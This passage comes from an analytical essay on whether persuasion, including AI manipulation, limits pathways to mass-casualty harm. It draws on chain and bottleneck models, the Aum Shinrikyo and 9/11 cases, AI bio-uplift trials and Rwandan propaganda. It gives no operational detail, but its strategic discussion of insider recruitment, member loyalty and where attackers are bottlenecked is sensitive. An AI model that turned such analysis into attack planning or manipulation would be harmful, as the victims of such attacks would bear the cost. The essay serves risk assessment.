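# Whether persuasion is ever the binding constraint in pathways to catastrophic harm

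## What would it mean for persuasion to be the binding constraint?

A person or group trying to cause a catastrophe, for instance by spreading a pathogen, needs materials, technical skill, money and secrecy. They usually also need some people to help and others to stand aside. One view is that would-be attackers nearly always lack the materials and skill, so better means of persuasion would add little to the danger. The opposing view is that willing and trustworthy people are often harder to find, so manipulation, including by AI systems, could add a great deal to the danger.

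The answer affects how governments and AI developers should rank risks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists "influence and manipulation" as a separate risk from cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks, and some AI developers now test their models for it. A separate entry suits the harms that manipulation does directly, such as swaying a vote, but leaves open how much manipulation contributes to the other risks, for example by winning over a laboratory technician whose help a biological attack needs. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay on existential risk from AI (the risk that AI destroys humanity or its long-term prospects), treats powerful persuasion as worth thinking about but leaves open whether to count it as a separate threat, as one instance of the difficulty of aligning AI with human intentions, or as one factor among many in how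 the world changes.

### Terms

A *pathway* is the sequence of steps an actor takes from intending a harm to causing it. *Catastrophic harm* means harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or worse. The threshold matters because persuasion is enough for many smaller crimes, such as confidence tricks, which require little besides a plausible story.

*Persuasion* is influence by communication that changes what a person believes or does. *Manipulation* is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning. Both definitions follow the taxonomy in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities. The taxonomy divides influence into persuasion, coercion (which works through threats and other incentives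 that a person cannot resist) and exploitation (which takes unjust advantage of a person's circumstances), so a threat does not count as persuasion. It then divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which relies on facts and sound argument, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) bases its experiments on this taxonomy and also treats coercion separately from persuasion.

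Rational persuasion and manipulation are harder to separate. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, a fitness coach may cite the proven health benefits of exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session. A recruiter for a violent group can likewise mix real grievances with false promises. Estimates of what "persuasion" adds will therefore be at least as large as estimates of what "manipulation" adds.

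*Cooperation* is the help, consent or inaction of other people that a pathway requires, however the actor obtains it. A *substitute* is another way of getting the same input, such as paying, threatening or replacing a person instead of persuading them. The *marginal contribution* of an input is how much the probability or size of a harm changes when that input improves and all else stays the same. *Uplift* is how much using an AI system improves an actor's chance of success, compared with the tools available without it. An AI system that writes excellent recruitment messages gives no uplift to a group whose human recruiters already fill every post.

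That leaves the *binding constraint*: the input whose shortage limits the outcome, so that relaxing it changes the outcome most.

### Where the phrase comes from

This use of "binding constraint" comes from development economics. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) proposed that governments choosing among economic reforms should look for the obstacle whose removal would do the most good and concentrate on that. The lists of recommended reforms were long, governments had limited political capital, and some countries that had carried out many of the reforms still grew slowly.

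Their formal version starts from an economy with several distortions, such as taxes or market failures. Write u for the welfare of the average member of society and τⱼ for the size of distortion j. A small change in τⱼ then has this effect:

du/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + (knock-on effects on the other distorted activities)

Here λⱼ is the direct gain from shrinking distortion j a little. The knock-on effects can add to that gain or cancel it, and economists can rarely work them out in advance. Hausmann and colleagues therefore advise reducing the distortion with the largest λ, because knock-on effects are less likely to cancel a large direct gain. The largest distortion may not have the largest λ. For example, scrapping a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing would hardly affect growth in a country whose main problem is that few people want to invest.

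Their comparison of Brazil and El Salvador shows how to tell whether a low input is the binding constraint. Both countries saved little in the 1990s. Brazilian borrowers paid heavily for the savings available, with an overnight interest rate above 30 percent after inflation in 1998, and the country had borrowed abroad almost to its limit. In El Salvador, interest rates were among the lowest in the region, and banks held more money than domestic borrowers wanted. When Salvadorans abroad began sending home much more money, domestic saving fell by nearly the same amount and investment did not rise. More savings would have helped Brazil but done little for El Salvador, even though the two countries had similar savings rates. Similarly, an extremist group's small membership does not show that a lack of members is what limits it.

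Which constraint is binding can also change over time. The Dominican Republic grew fast for more than a decade after modest reforms because it had found a way around its main obstacle, but a banking crisis struck in 2002. Hausmann and colleagues read the crash as a sign that growth had made the country's weak institutions more damaging, to the point where they may have become the binding constraint. Similarly, an input that does not limit attackers today could become the binding constraint once they have solved their other problems.

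### The bottleneck model and the chain model

The term "binding constraint" means different things in two simple models, and much of the dispute about persuasion depends on which model a person has in mind.

In the bottleneck model, the outcome equals the smallest input. Suppose a group has 10 percent of the materials its plan requires, 5 percent of the skill, 30 percent of the people, 40 percent of the secrecy and 50 percent of the means of delivery. It achieves 5 percent of the planned harm. Recruiting more people would not increase the harm. Doubling the skill would raise the outcome to 10 percent, but further skill would add nothing unless the group also obtained more materials. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a paper on why some countries are so much richer than others, invokes the proverb that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. The proverb describes the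 bottleneck model, despite the word "chain".

The chain model multiplies where the bottleneck model takes the minimum. It goes back to Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, which takes its name from the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, and it exploded because one kind of component malfunctioned in the cold. Kremer gave each task in a production process a quality q, the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, when a given worker does the task. A q of 0.95 can describe a worker who does the task perfectly 95 percent of the time and ruins the product otherwise. Expected output is then

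E(y) = kᵃ × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB

where k is capital, a is a fixed exponent, n is the number of tasks, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes. For a pathway to harm, only the product in brackets matters: the probability of success is the probability of the first step times that of the second, and so on to the last.

In this example, a pathway has five steps with invented chances of success: 0.1 for materials, 0.05 for skill, 0.3 for people (getting all the cooperation the plan needs), 0.4 for secrecy and 0.5 for delivery. Their product is 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000.

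Doubling any one of the steps doubles the result to 0.0006, whether that step was the weakest or the strongest. The steps differ partly in their headroom, the factor by which each can still rise before it reaches certainty. The chance for skill can rise 20-fold, and the chance for people at most 3.3-fold. The table gives the overall chance of success if a single step became certain, first with the original numbers and then with the chance for people cut to 0.003.

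| Step made certain | Original chance | Headroom | Overall chance, people originally at 0.3 | Overall chance, people originally at 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.0003 | 0.000003 |
| Materials | 0.1 | 10-fold | 0.003 | 0.00003 |
| Skill | 0.05 | 20-fold | 0.006 | 0.00006 |
| People | 0.3 or 0.003 | 3.3-fold or 333-fold | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Secrecy | 0.4 | 2.5-fold | 0.00075 | 0.0000075 |
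| Delivery | 0.5 | 2-fold | 0.0006 | 0.000006 |

If the number for people is 0.3, a perfect persuader who won over everyone the plan needed would raise the overall chance to 0.001, while perfect skill would raise it to 0.006. If the number for people is 0.003, perhaps because the plan depends on one honest official breaking the law, perfect skill would raise the overall chance to only 0.00006, while perfect persuasion would still raise it to 0.001. Two people can therefore agree on the model and on four of the five numbers and still disagree about whether persuasion is the binding constraint.

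The steps also differ in how hard they are to improve. Twenty-fold headroom in skill is of little use to a group if doubling its skill would take ten years and a state laboratory, while a month of sending messages would double its chance of finding the right people. In the chain model, the binding constraint is therefore the step where an improvement within the actor's reach multiplies the result most. An AI system that made persuasion much easier could matter even if that step had modest headroom, though its effect could never exceed that headroom. It could also matter if persuasion were not the binding constraint, because raising the chance of finding the right people from 0.3 to 0.45 makes the catastrophe 1.5 times as likely, whatever an improvement in skill would have done.

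Kremer showed that improving any one step in the chain is worth more when the other steps are better. At the original numbers, doubling the chance for people adds 0.0003. If skill stood at 0.5 instead of 0.05, the same doubling would add 0.003. An AI system that supplied technical skill would therefore also raise the value of persuasion. If skill is what attackers lack today, that is a reason to discount persuasion only while skill stays scarce. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), which builds on Kremer's model to study AI in ordinary work, finds that the gains from automation depend on how tasks fit together in a workflow as well as on how many of them AI can do.

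Kremer's assumption that mistakes at different tasks are independent fits conspiracies badly, because every new recruit is one more person who might talk. If better persuasion doubled the chance of recruiting the needed people from 0.3 to 0.6, but the wider circle of confidants halved the chance of secrecy from 0.4 to 0.2, the overall chance of success would stay at 0.0003. Economic reformers face the same problem with knock-on effects.

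Kremer also assumed that quantity cannot make up for quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. That is reasonable for technical skill, but willingness can work differently because a group can often keep asking. Suppose any one of 100 people could fill a role, and each would agree with a probability of 0.01, independently of the others. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. If only one particular person could fill the role, the chance is 0.01. A recruiter of modest talent is therefore much more likely to succeed when many people could fill the role, though this calculation ignores the risk that one of them goes to the police.

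The bottleneck model is useful for estimating the size of a harm when a plan uses its inputs in fixed proportions, as when the amount of one ingredient limits how much poison can be made. The chain model is useful for estimating whether a plan will succeed at all, which is what most arguments about persuasion and catastrophe concern.

### Is cooperation necessary, is it scarce, and would persuasion supply it?

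Persuasion can be the binding constraint on a pathway only if the pathway needs other people's cooperation, if that cooperation is scarcer than the other inputs, and if better persuasion would supply it. It is easy to establish one of these conditions and assume the rest.

*Causal inference based on counterfactuals* describes a model from epidemiology, by Rothman, in which an event happens when a set of factors is jointly sufficient for it and every factor in the set is needed. Drinking contaminated water is not sufficient for cholera, because other factors must also be present, but it is necessary if it belongs to every set that produces cholera. Similarly, an insider's cooperation may be necessary for one pathway to catastrophe, such as theft from a guarded store, but not for catastrophe in general, because a skilled person working alone might be able to take another pathway.

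An input can be necessary and still be plentiful. Some formal work on automation uses "bottleneck" to mean something close to necessity, which can cause confusion. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) quotes the economist Restrepo's definition, under which a task is a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless either the amount of that task or the value of one more unit of it also grows without limit. A task can meet this definition even if far more of it is available today than anyone can use.

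Development economists have met this problem in practice with finance, which every business needs. *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth*, by Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues, lists the difficulty of disproving a finance constraint among the most troublesome findings from more than a decade of diagnosing economies. Cooperation can be mistaken for a binding constraint in the same way. Almost any large plot involved people who helped or looked away, but that alone does not show that the plotters had trouble finding them.

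To test for scarcity, one has to compare. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, argue that skills hold back an economy only when they are scarcer than the inputs that go with them. Ghana greatly expanded schooling after 1970, for example, and its income per person stagnated. They look for four signs that an input binds, and each has a counterpart for cooperation:

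- The input commands a high price. Plotters would offer large sums, or run large risks, to gain one more helper.
- More of the input produces more output. Plots would get further when willing helpers became available.
- People try to get around the shortage. Plotters would redesign their plans to need fewer people.
- Activities that use little of the input thrive, as camels outnumber hippos where water is short. Attacks by individuals would be common compared with attacks that need a team.

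None of these signs is conclusive. Lone attackers might be common because the police find groups more easily. In that case the binding constraint would be secrecy, and a skilled recruiter would hurt a group by making it easier to find.

Even when helpers are scarce, persuasion may not relieve the shortage. Santos and Hani separate three reasons why a firm may go without the skills it needs: too few people have them, the firm cannot reach the people who do, or hiring them is too costly or risky. An attacker can lack helpers for the same reasons. If too few people are willing, better persuasion may create more of them. If willing people exist but cannot find one another, the attacker needs a way to search. If approaching strangers is dangerous because any of them might be an informer, a more convincing message helps only to the extent that it makes people less likely to report it. If the shortage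 is of experts, persuasion cannot give willing volunteers the skills they lack, such as microbiology.

If an attacker could get the same help about as easily with money, threats or a machine, better persuasion would change how the attacker gets that help but would barely change the chance of success. Human recruiters, fraudsters and propagandists are also already at work, so better persuasion adds only the cooperation that they fail to obtain and a better persuader would obtain.

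### Attributing catastrophes to persuasion

These conditions concern a single pathway. Comparing AI persuasion with other dangers across all pathways requires a definition of how much risk it accounts for. A natural definition is the probability that a catastrophe occurs and would not have occurred if people had solved the problem of AI persuasion and all else had stayed the same. Dividing this by the total probability of catastrophe gives persuasion's share of the risk.

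Shares defined this way can add up to more than 100 percent. For example, AI might be responsible for part of two steps in the invented chain, whose overall chance is 0.0003. Without AI manipulation, the chance for people would be 0.2 instead of 0.3, and without AI technical advice, the chance for skill would be 0.01 instead of 0.05. Removing the manipulation lowers the overall chance to 0.0002, so manipulation has a share of one third. Removing the technical advice lowers it to 0.00006, so technical advice has a share of 80 percent. Both figures assume that removing AI help never causes a catastrophe. The shares add up to 113 percent, but removing both kinds of help would prevent only 87 percent of the risk, because some catastrophes need both and are counted under each.

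Epidemiologists know this from the attributable fraction, which is the difference between the average risk of a disease in the whole population and the risk among people not exposed to some factor, divided by the average risk. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, points out that fractions calculated for one factor at a time usually add up to more than 100 percent. The same heart attack, for example, may have required both high blood pressure and high cholesterol. Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* describes a continuing debate over whether fractions within a single statistical model may total more than 100 percent, but shares calculated one at a time for the steps in the chain clearly can. So even if technical skill accounts for 80 percent of the risk, persuasion can account for more than 20 percent.

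The definition can also understate a share. Suppose a group deceives a guard into opening a door, but would have bribed the guard if the deception had failed. The catastrophe would have happened anyway, so neither deception nor bribery gets a share of it. Attackers may have many such alternatives in a society that is bad at coordinating against threats, in which case solving any one problem, including persuasion, would prevent few catastrophes.

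The phrase "solved the problem of AI persuasion" is the hardest part of the definition to pin down. Levine argues that an attributable fraction means little as a measure of prevention unless someone can name an intervention that would remove the excess risk and change nothing else. In her example, persuading people to eat better and move more would reduce obesity, and so would widespread liposuction, but the two would affect deaths very differently. Solving AI persuasion might mean training models to refuse to deceive, teaching staff at sensitive sites to verify every unusual request, or giving everyone an AI assistant that flags manipulation. Verification would also stop human impostors, so it would prevent catastrophes in which AI had no part. Refusals built into one company's models would not stop an attacker who uses another's.

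How broadly persuasion is defined matters just as much. Levine notes that a researcher could attribute 100 percent of breast cancer to being older than 15 without learning anything about its causes. If persuasion includes every communication that influences what someone does, even a message telling an accomplice where to meet, then nearly every plot with more than one member involves it. Estimating what AI manipulation adds requires a narrower comparison of the same plotters, who have the same money and human recruiters, with and without the AI system.

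## What has stopped terrorist groups from causing mass death?

Security analysts commonly describe the threat from a group as its intent multiplied by its capability. Intent is how much the group wants to cause a harm, and capability is how well it could do so if it tried. This is a chain model with two steps, so a group that entirely lacks intent or capability poses no threat. Persuasion mostly increases intent, though a group can also gain capability by winning over someone with rare skills or access.

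At least one of the two has been scarce. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after the cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, several senior American public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. By 2019, no terrorist had killed thousands of people with any of these weapons. The deadliest terrorist attack in history, on 11 September 2001, killed nearly 3,000 people with hijacked airliners.

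### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo's failure to cause mass death suggests that a lack of willing people is not the main thing that has stopped terrorists. Shoko Asahara founded the group as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. It had about 4,000 members by 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995, along with some two dozen properties and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes the cult's biological weapons programme as the most extensive yet uncovered outside a government. The cult was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of the biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a physician.

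Asahara needed only a few followers who were willing to kill. About a dozen people in his inner circle, roughly one in 800 of the group's members, personally carried out the assassinations and the chemical and biological attacks. Others staffed the production sites, probably often without knowing what they were helping to make.

Asahara wanted to hasten the end of the world, but the cult's biological weapons failed. In 1990 and again in 1993, it released what it hoped were deadly agents in and around Tokyo. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, not even the members who accidentally inhaled some of the material. The cult's chemical attack on the subway did kill people. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016) puts the toll at thirteen dead and more than 5,500 injured.

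Much of the evidence about the biological programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), by Yuki, Hough and colleagues. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led the project, and his team interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the project's early stages, thinks any one of several problems would have been enough to make the programme fail. The cult probably never obtained a dangerous microbe, and would probably have struggled to grow one. If it had succeeded, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves, and their crude methods of release would have sickened few other people. The chance of success was close to zero at several technical steps, while the chance of getting the people it needed was already high and could not have risen much.

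One episode shows how little a willing helper could add. After a failed attempt to steal a microbe from a laboratory, the cult apparently got a sample through an outside sympathiser with the right access, though the details are unclear. The strain was harmless, so the help brought the cult no closer to a weapon.

Danzig attributed the failure largely to a lack of skill. At the launch of the report, he said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas people with suitable training can make chemical weapons by following a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

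### Skill that people cannot write down

Danzig's "hands-on feel" is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire through practice and cannot fully put into words. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that biological weapons programmes are slow and expensive and rarely achieve what their sponsors expect, however much the sponsors invest. Most of the programmes she studies belonged to governments, which had far more money and staff than any terrorist group.

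*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, also by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, uses the Soviet anthrax weapon as one of its main examples. Scientists at a Russian institute designed the weapon and sent samples and detailed instructions to a factory in Kazakhstan, but the factory's staff could not make it until a team of the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took three more years, and the whole transfer took five.

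Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes such delays to how tacit knowledge is spread across individuals, teams and organisations. Individuals may not know which of their habits matter. Teams lose most of their shared knowledge when they split up. Some knowledge also lies in how an organisation arranges its work, so no single person can have all of it. Secret programmes tend to organise themselves in ways that hinder learning, because they fear detection.

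Her evidence supports the view that skill is scarce, but it also shows how much acquiring skill depends on cooperation. The Kazakh factory lacked skill until particular people arrived, and the Soviet state could order its scientists to travel. A terrorist group would have to persuade, pay or threaten such people, and each of them would have to keep the secret. Terrorist groups may therefore lack skill partly because they can't get help from the people who have it.

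Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that biosecurity specialists rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as an obstacle. They distinguish routine laboratory skills, many of which a novice can learn in weeks, from expert judgement, which takes years. They think the simplest route to biological misuse needs only routine skills. Their objection to the Soviet example is reasonable, since a terrorist would not need to match a military weapon made on an industrial scale. But Aum's chief biologist also failed, despite having far more than routine training.

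### Mueller's barriers to nuclear terrorism

In *The Atomic Terrorist*, the political scientist John Mueller (2008) lists 20 barriers to nuclear terrorism that a group would have to overcome one after another, and concludes that success is vanishingly unlikely. With an even chance at each barrier, a group would succeed about once in a million attempts (0.5²⁰). With a one-in-three chance at each, it would succeed less than once in three billion attempts.

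About eight of the 20 barriers concern people more than physics. The group must corrupt insiders where the nuclear material is kept, and those insiders must stay loyal throughout. Smugglers must not be tempted by reward money. The group must also assemble scientists and technicians who remain committed for months or years, while their relatives and colleagues raise no alarm and nobody on the team accidentally reveals the plan. It also needs accomplices it can trust along the shipping route and in the target country.

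If a group had even odds of clearing each of the 20 barriers, its chance of success would be about one in a million. Perfect persuasion would remove these eight barriers and raise that chance to about one in 4,000. Perfect skill and materials would instead remove the other 12 and raise it to one in 256. The need for loyal people therefore accounts for a large part of the difficulty, even in a list that sceptics use to show how hard a bomb is to build.

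Neither figure estimates the real risk, because the odds are illustrative and the barriers are not independent. A group disciplined enough to keep its insiders loyal would probably keep its scientists loyal too, so the chance of success is higher than the product of the odds.

The Tobin Project's *Make America Safe* is less reassuring about the technical barriers. It cites repeated government studies that concluded a sophisticated group might well be able to make a crude bomb once it had enough nuclear material. It also recounts that Osama bin Laden tried several times to buy such material and recruit nuclear experts, efforts that included a meeting with two senior Pakistani nuclear scientists. Al-Qaeda evidently thought expert help was worth its leader's time and risk, which is one sign that such help was scarce.

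### Trials of AI help in the laboratory

AI might supply skills that novices lack, and researchers have begun to measure how much it helps. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, 2025) reports a pilot with ten novices. Those with AI help did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The largest trial so far, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with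 five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group got further on most intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task in the trial by Hong and colleagues. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, so clumsy laboratory work seemed to be the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. The success rate among those 29 was 41 percent, compared with 21 percent among the original 56. Wrong advice from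 the AI models explained part of the failure. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so the trial probably understates what a novice could get from AI today.

AI helps novices much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with the internet alone. The gains are smaller for written attack plans. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues had experts grade non-experts' plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and confirmed a material improvement only for the radiological ones. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 novices used one of two AI models to plan how to reconstruct a virus, and 17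 scored zero.

All of these trials assume intent. Gupta and colleagues assigned each participant an imaginary attacker's life history and motives. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and blocked email and messaging so that participants couldn't ask anyone for help. Their trial therefore compared novices using AI with novices working alone. A novice working with a willing expert might have done far better than either, but nobody has tested this.

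GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect. Forecasters seem to expect only part of the effect to carry over. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they linked a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial to a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, whereas the chain model alone would imply a fivefold rise. The smaller figure makes sense if much of the risk comes from people who already have the skills, or if success in a well-stocked laboratory only partly predicts success in a real attack.

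### How few people try

If basic laboratory skill is common, as Jia and colleagues argue, something other than a lack of skill must explain why attacks are so rare. They cite an estimate that American institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. At that rate, American institutions produce about 1.3 million graduates in ten years, and almost none of them has attempted mass murder.

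Bleek counts only two known non-state efforts to make and spread anthrax or airborne biological weapons: Aum's, and the anthrax letters sent to American politicians and media offices in 2001, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory had sent the letters on his own, although a later scientific review questioned part of the evidence. If the FBI was right, one skilled man who needed nobody's cooperation killed more people with a biological agent than Aum, a cult of 10,000, did. This is good evidence that skill and access matter more than numbers. It is also evidence that few people with the skill intend such an attack, since thousands had comparable training and only one of them did this. However, a list of known cases leaves out undiscovered plots and plans that people dropped early.

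Governments show a similar pattern. According to the Cato Institute's *Nuclear Alarmism*, dozens of technically capable countries have considered building nuclear weapons, but very few have done so. Most of these countries had the capability or could have acquired it, but decided against building the weapons. Even forecasts that seemed optimistic at the time predicted too many nuclear powers.

Terrorist groups also find it hard to attract members. The sociologist Charles Kurzman opens *The Missing Martyrs* (2011) with a recent graduate of his own university who in 2006 drove a rented car into a crowded part of the campus, planning to kill as many people as possible, though nobody died. Kurzman asks why such attacks are so uncommon when militants have appealed to so many Muslims. According to a review in Times Higher Education, *The Missing Martyrs* (2011), only a minuscule proportion of Muslims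 have ever engaged in terrorism. Cimino (2011), in *Book*, summarises Kurzman's account of the militants as people who miss their targets, win few followers and quarrel among themselves.

In the attacks of 11 September 2001, willing recruits and a believable lie largely took the place of a weapons programme. The plot needed 19 men willing to take part in a hijacking, including a few who could steer an airliner, a skill that ordinary flight schools taught. It also depended on passengers and crew not resisting. Earlier hijackers had usually landed the plane and negotiated, so sitting still seemed safest, and one of the hijackers told the passengers over the radio that the plane was returning to the airport. On the fourth plane, passengers learned by telephone what had happened to the others and fought back, and the plane never reached its target.

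### What another member adds and costs

A group that lacks skill can try to recruit it, but every recruit can also betray the group. The Modern War Institute's *The Terrorist's Dilemma* summarises the political scientist Jacob Shapiro's account of how leaders handle this problem as a trade-off between security and control. Members of a terrorist group have different aims, and some waste money or attack the wrong targets. An ordinary employer would respond with reports, accounts and supervision, but in a secret organisation the police could use any report as evidence and any meeting as a chance to catch members. Leaders who avoid these tools have to put up with the waste. In *The terrorist's dilemma*, Shapiro asks whether the tools leaders use to monitor and discipline their members create weaknesses that governments can exploit.

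A simple calculation shows how this limits the size of a group. Suppose a plot needs one kind of expertise, and each member has a 10 percent chance of bringing it. Suppose also that each member has a 5 percent chance of exposing the plot, through betrayal or careless talk. With n members, the chance that the group has the expertise and stays secret is

(1 − 0.9ⁿ) × 0.95ⁿ

Each recruit raises the first factor and lowers the second. The last column of the table shows the result if each member has only a 1 percent chance of exposing the plot.

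| Members | Chance of having the expertise | Expertise and secrecy, 5 percent risk per member | Expertise and secrecy, 1 percent risk per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| 40 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.66 |

At a 5 percent risk, the group does best with 10 or 11 members. A gifted recruiter who brought in 30 more would cut its chance of success by two thirds. If someone instead made the existing members loyal enough to lower the risk to 1 percent, the group could grow to about 23 and its chance of success would nearly double, to 0.72. With these invented numbers, persuasion that keeps members loyal helps a plot more than persuasion that attracts them. A recruiter who could pick out the one person with the right expertise would help even more, because the group could then stay small.

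Aum kept its members quiet by means other than persuasion. After a follower accidentally drowned in 1988, the cult secretly burned the body, and when the dead man's best friend tried to leave, members killed him. Members who had taken part in a crime found it hard to contemplate leaving because they were now guilty themselves. The cult's secrecy was still fragile. In 1990 the police, who didn't know about the weapons, arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Aum took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities.

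### Was Aum unskilled or badly run?

Aum's failure is the best evidence that a lack of skill holds terrorists back, but the cult may instead have been too badly run to use the skill it had. Bleek describes short attention spans, little patience for technical problems and a leader whose whims set the programme's direction. In one case, the cult tested its product on mice, which showed no ill effects, and then released large amounts of it anyway.

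That suggests bad news either did not reach Asahara or did not matter to him. Bleek records no case of Asahara punishing a scientist for reporting a failure, but people who had seen the cult kill a man for trying to leave had good reason not to bring Asahara unwelcome results. If this was the main problem, hiring a better microbiologist would have achieved little, because Asahara would have ignored or frightened the new scientist too.

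The same leader ran the chemical programme with the same kind of followers. It was also wasteful, and several of its attempted assassinations failed, but it produced a nerve agent that killed people. Bad management therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The organisation partly succeeded at the technically easier task and failed completely at the harder one, as one would expect if skill was the tighter limit.

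In neither explanation was the problem a shortage of willing followers. But Aum may have lacked a specialist who could have told Asahara why the programme was failing. It put a man trained on viruses in charge of growing bacteria, which suggests that it had nobody better among its 10,000 members. Although Asahara was persuasive enough to attract those members, he apparently could not win over such a specialist.

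### Low intent, or deterrence by difficulty?

The rarity of attempts is just as open to interpretation. Very few people may want to kill on this scale, or more people may want to but never try because they expect to fail. In the second case, capability is the limit, and intent looks low partly because people lack the capability to act on it.

Asahara's choices fit the second explanation to some extent. When his biological weapons kept failing, he turned to chemical ones, and according to Bleek he came to believe that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. The difficulty changed his choice of weapon but not his wish to kill. If other would-be attackers reason like this, easier weapons would lead to more attempts and a higher success rate. Doubling the chance of success might also double the number of people who try, which would quadruple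 the expected number of successful attacks.

Difficulty cannot explain why easy attacks are rare, however. Almost anyone can drive a car into a crowd, and guns are widely available in the United States. Deseret News' *Why are there so few Muslim terrorists?* counts 123 people murdered by Muslim extremists in the United States in roughly a decade and a half after September 2001, out of more than 240,000 homicides. Police work must account for some of this rarity, and people who want to kill thousands may not bother with an attack that kills five. But if many people lacked only the technical skill for a larger attack, far more of them would presumably have used a car or a gun instead. Low intent is the better explanation for the population as a whole.

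Among people in general, intent has been scarcer than capability, but the few groups that already have the intent have been limited more by capability. Aum and al-Qaeda, for example, both wanted weapons of mass destruction but lacked enough material and expertise.

A catastrophe requires people who are both able and willing to cause it. Suppose that one in 1,000 of those 1.3 million biology graduates could carry out a serious biological attack, and that one in 100,000 would want to. If the two traits are independent, 1,300 people could do it, 13 would want to, and the expected number in both groups is 0.013. Technical help, including from AI, would make the 13 more able, while persuasion would make the 1,300 more willing. A group that knew who the 1,300 were would need to persuade only one of them. Laboratory trials have measured the effect of technical help with some care. The evidence on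 persuasion from these two cases consists of a sympathiser's harmless sample and bin Laden's meeting with two scientists.

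## Did propaganda decide who took part in mass violence?

The case for persuasion as the binding constraint is strongest for mass violence, because killing large numbers of people with simple weapons takes enormous numbers of participants, and will until governments can replace soldiers with machines. In the Rwandan genocide of 1994, civilians killed mostly with machetes and clubs, and courts later prosecuted about 510,000 people for violent crimes. Aum Shinrikyo, by contrast, needed rare technical skill and about a dozen members who were willing to kill.

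### Radio reception and participation in Rwanda

In 1994 Rwanda had a Hutu majority and a Tutsi minority of about 10 percent. On 6 April, attackers shot down the plane of the Hutu president, Juvénal Habyarimana. Hutu extremists took over the government within days. By late July, soldiers, militias and civilians had killed at least 500,000 Tutsi and many Hutu who opposed the killing. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a popular station that Hutu hardliners had launched the year before, called Tutsi cockroaches and urged listeners to exterminate them.

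It is hard to tell how many people the station moved to kill. Comparing listeners with non-listeners would not show this, because people who already hated Tutsi may have been more likely to tune in. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, avoided this problem by using differences in radio reception caused by Rwanda's hills. A hill between a transmitter and a village blocks the signal, and its presence should be unrelated to how the villagers felt about Tutsi.

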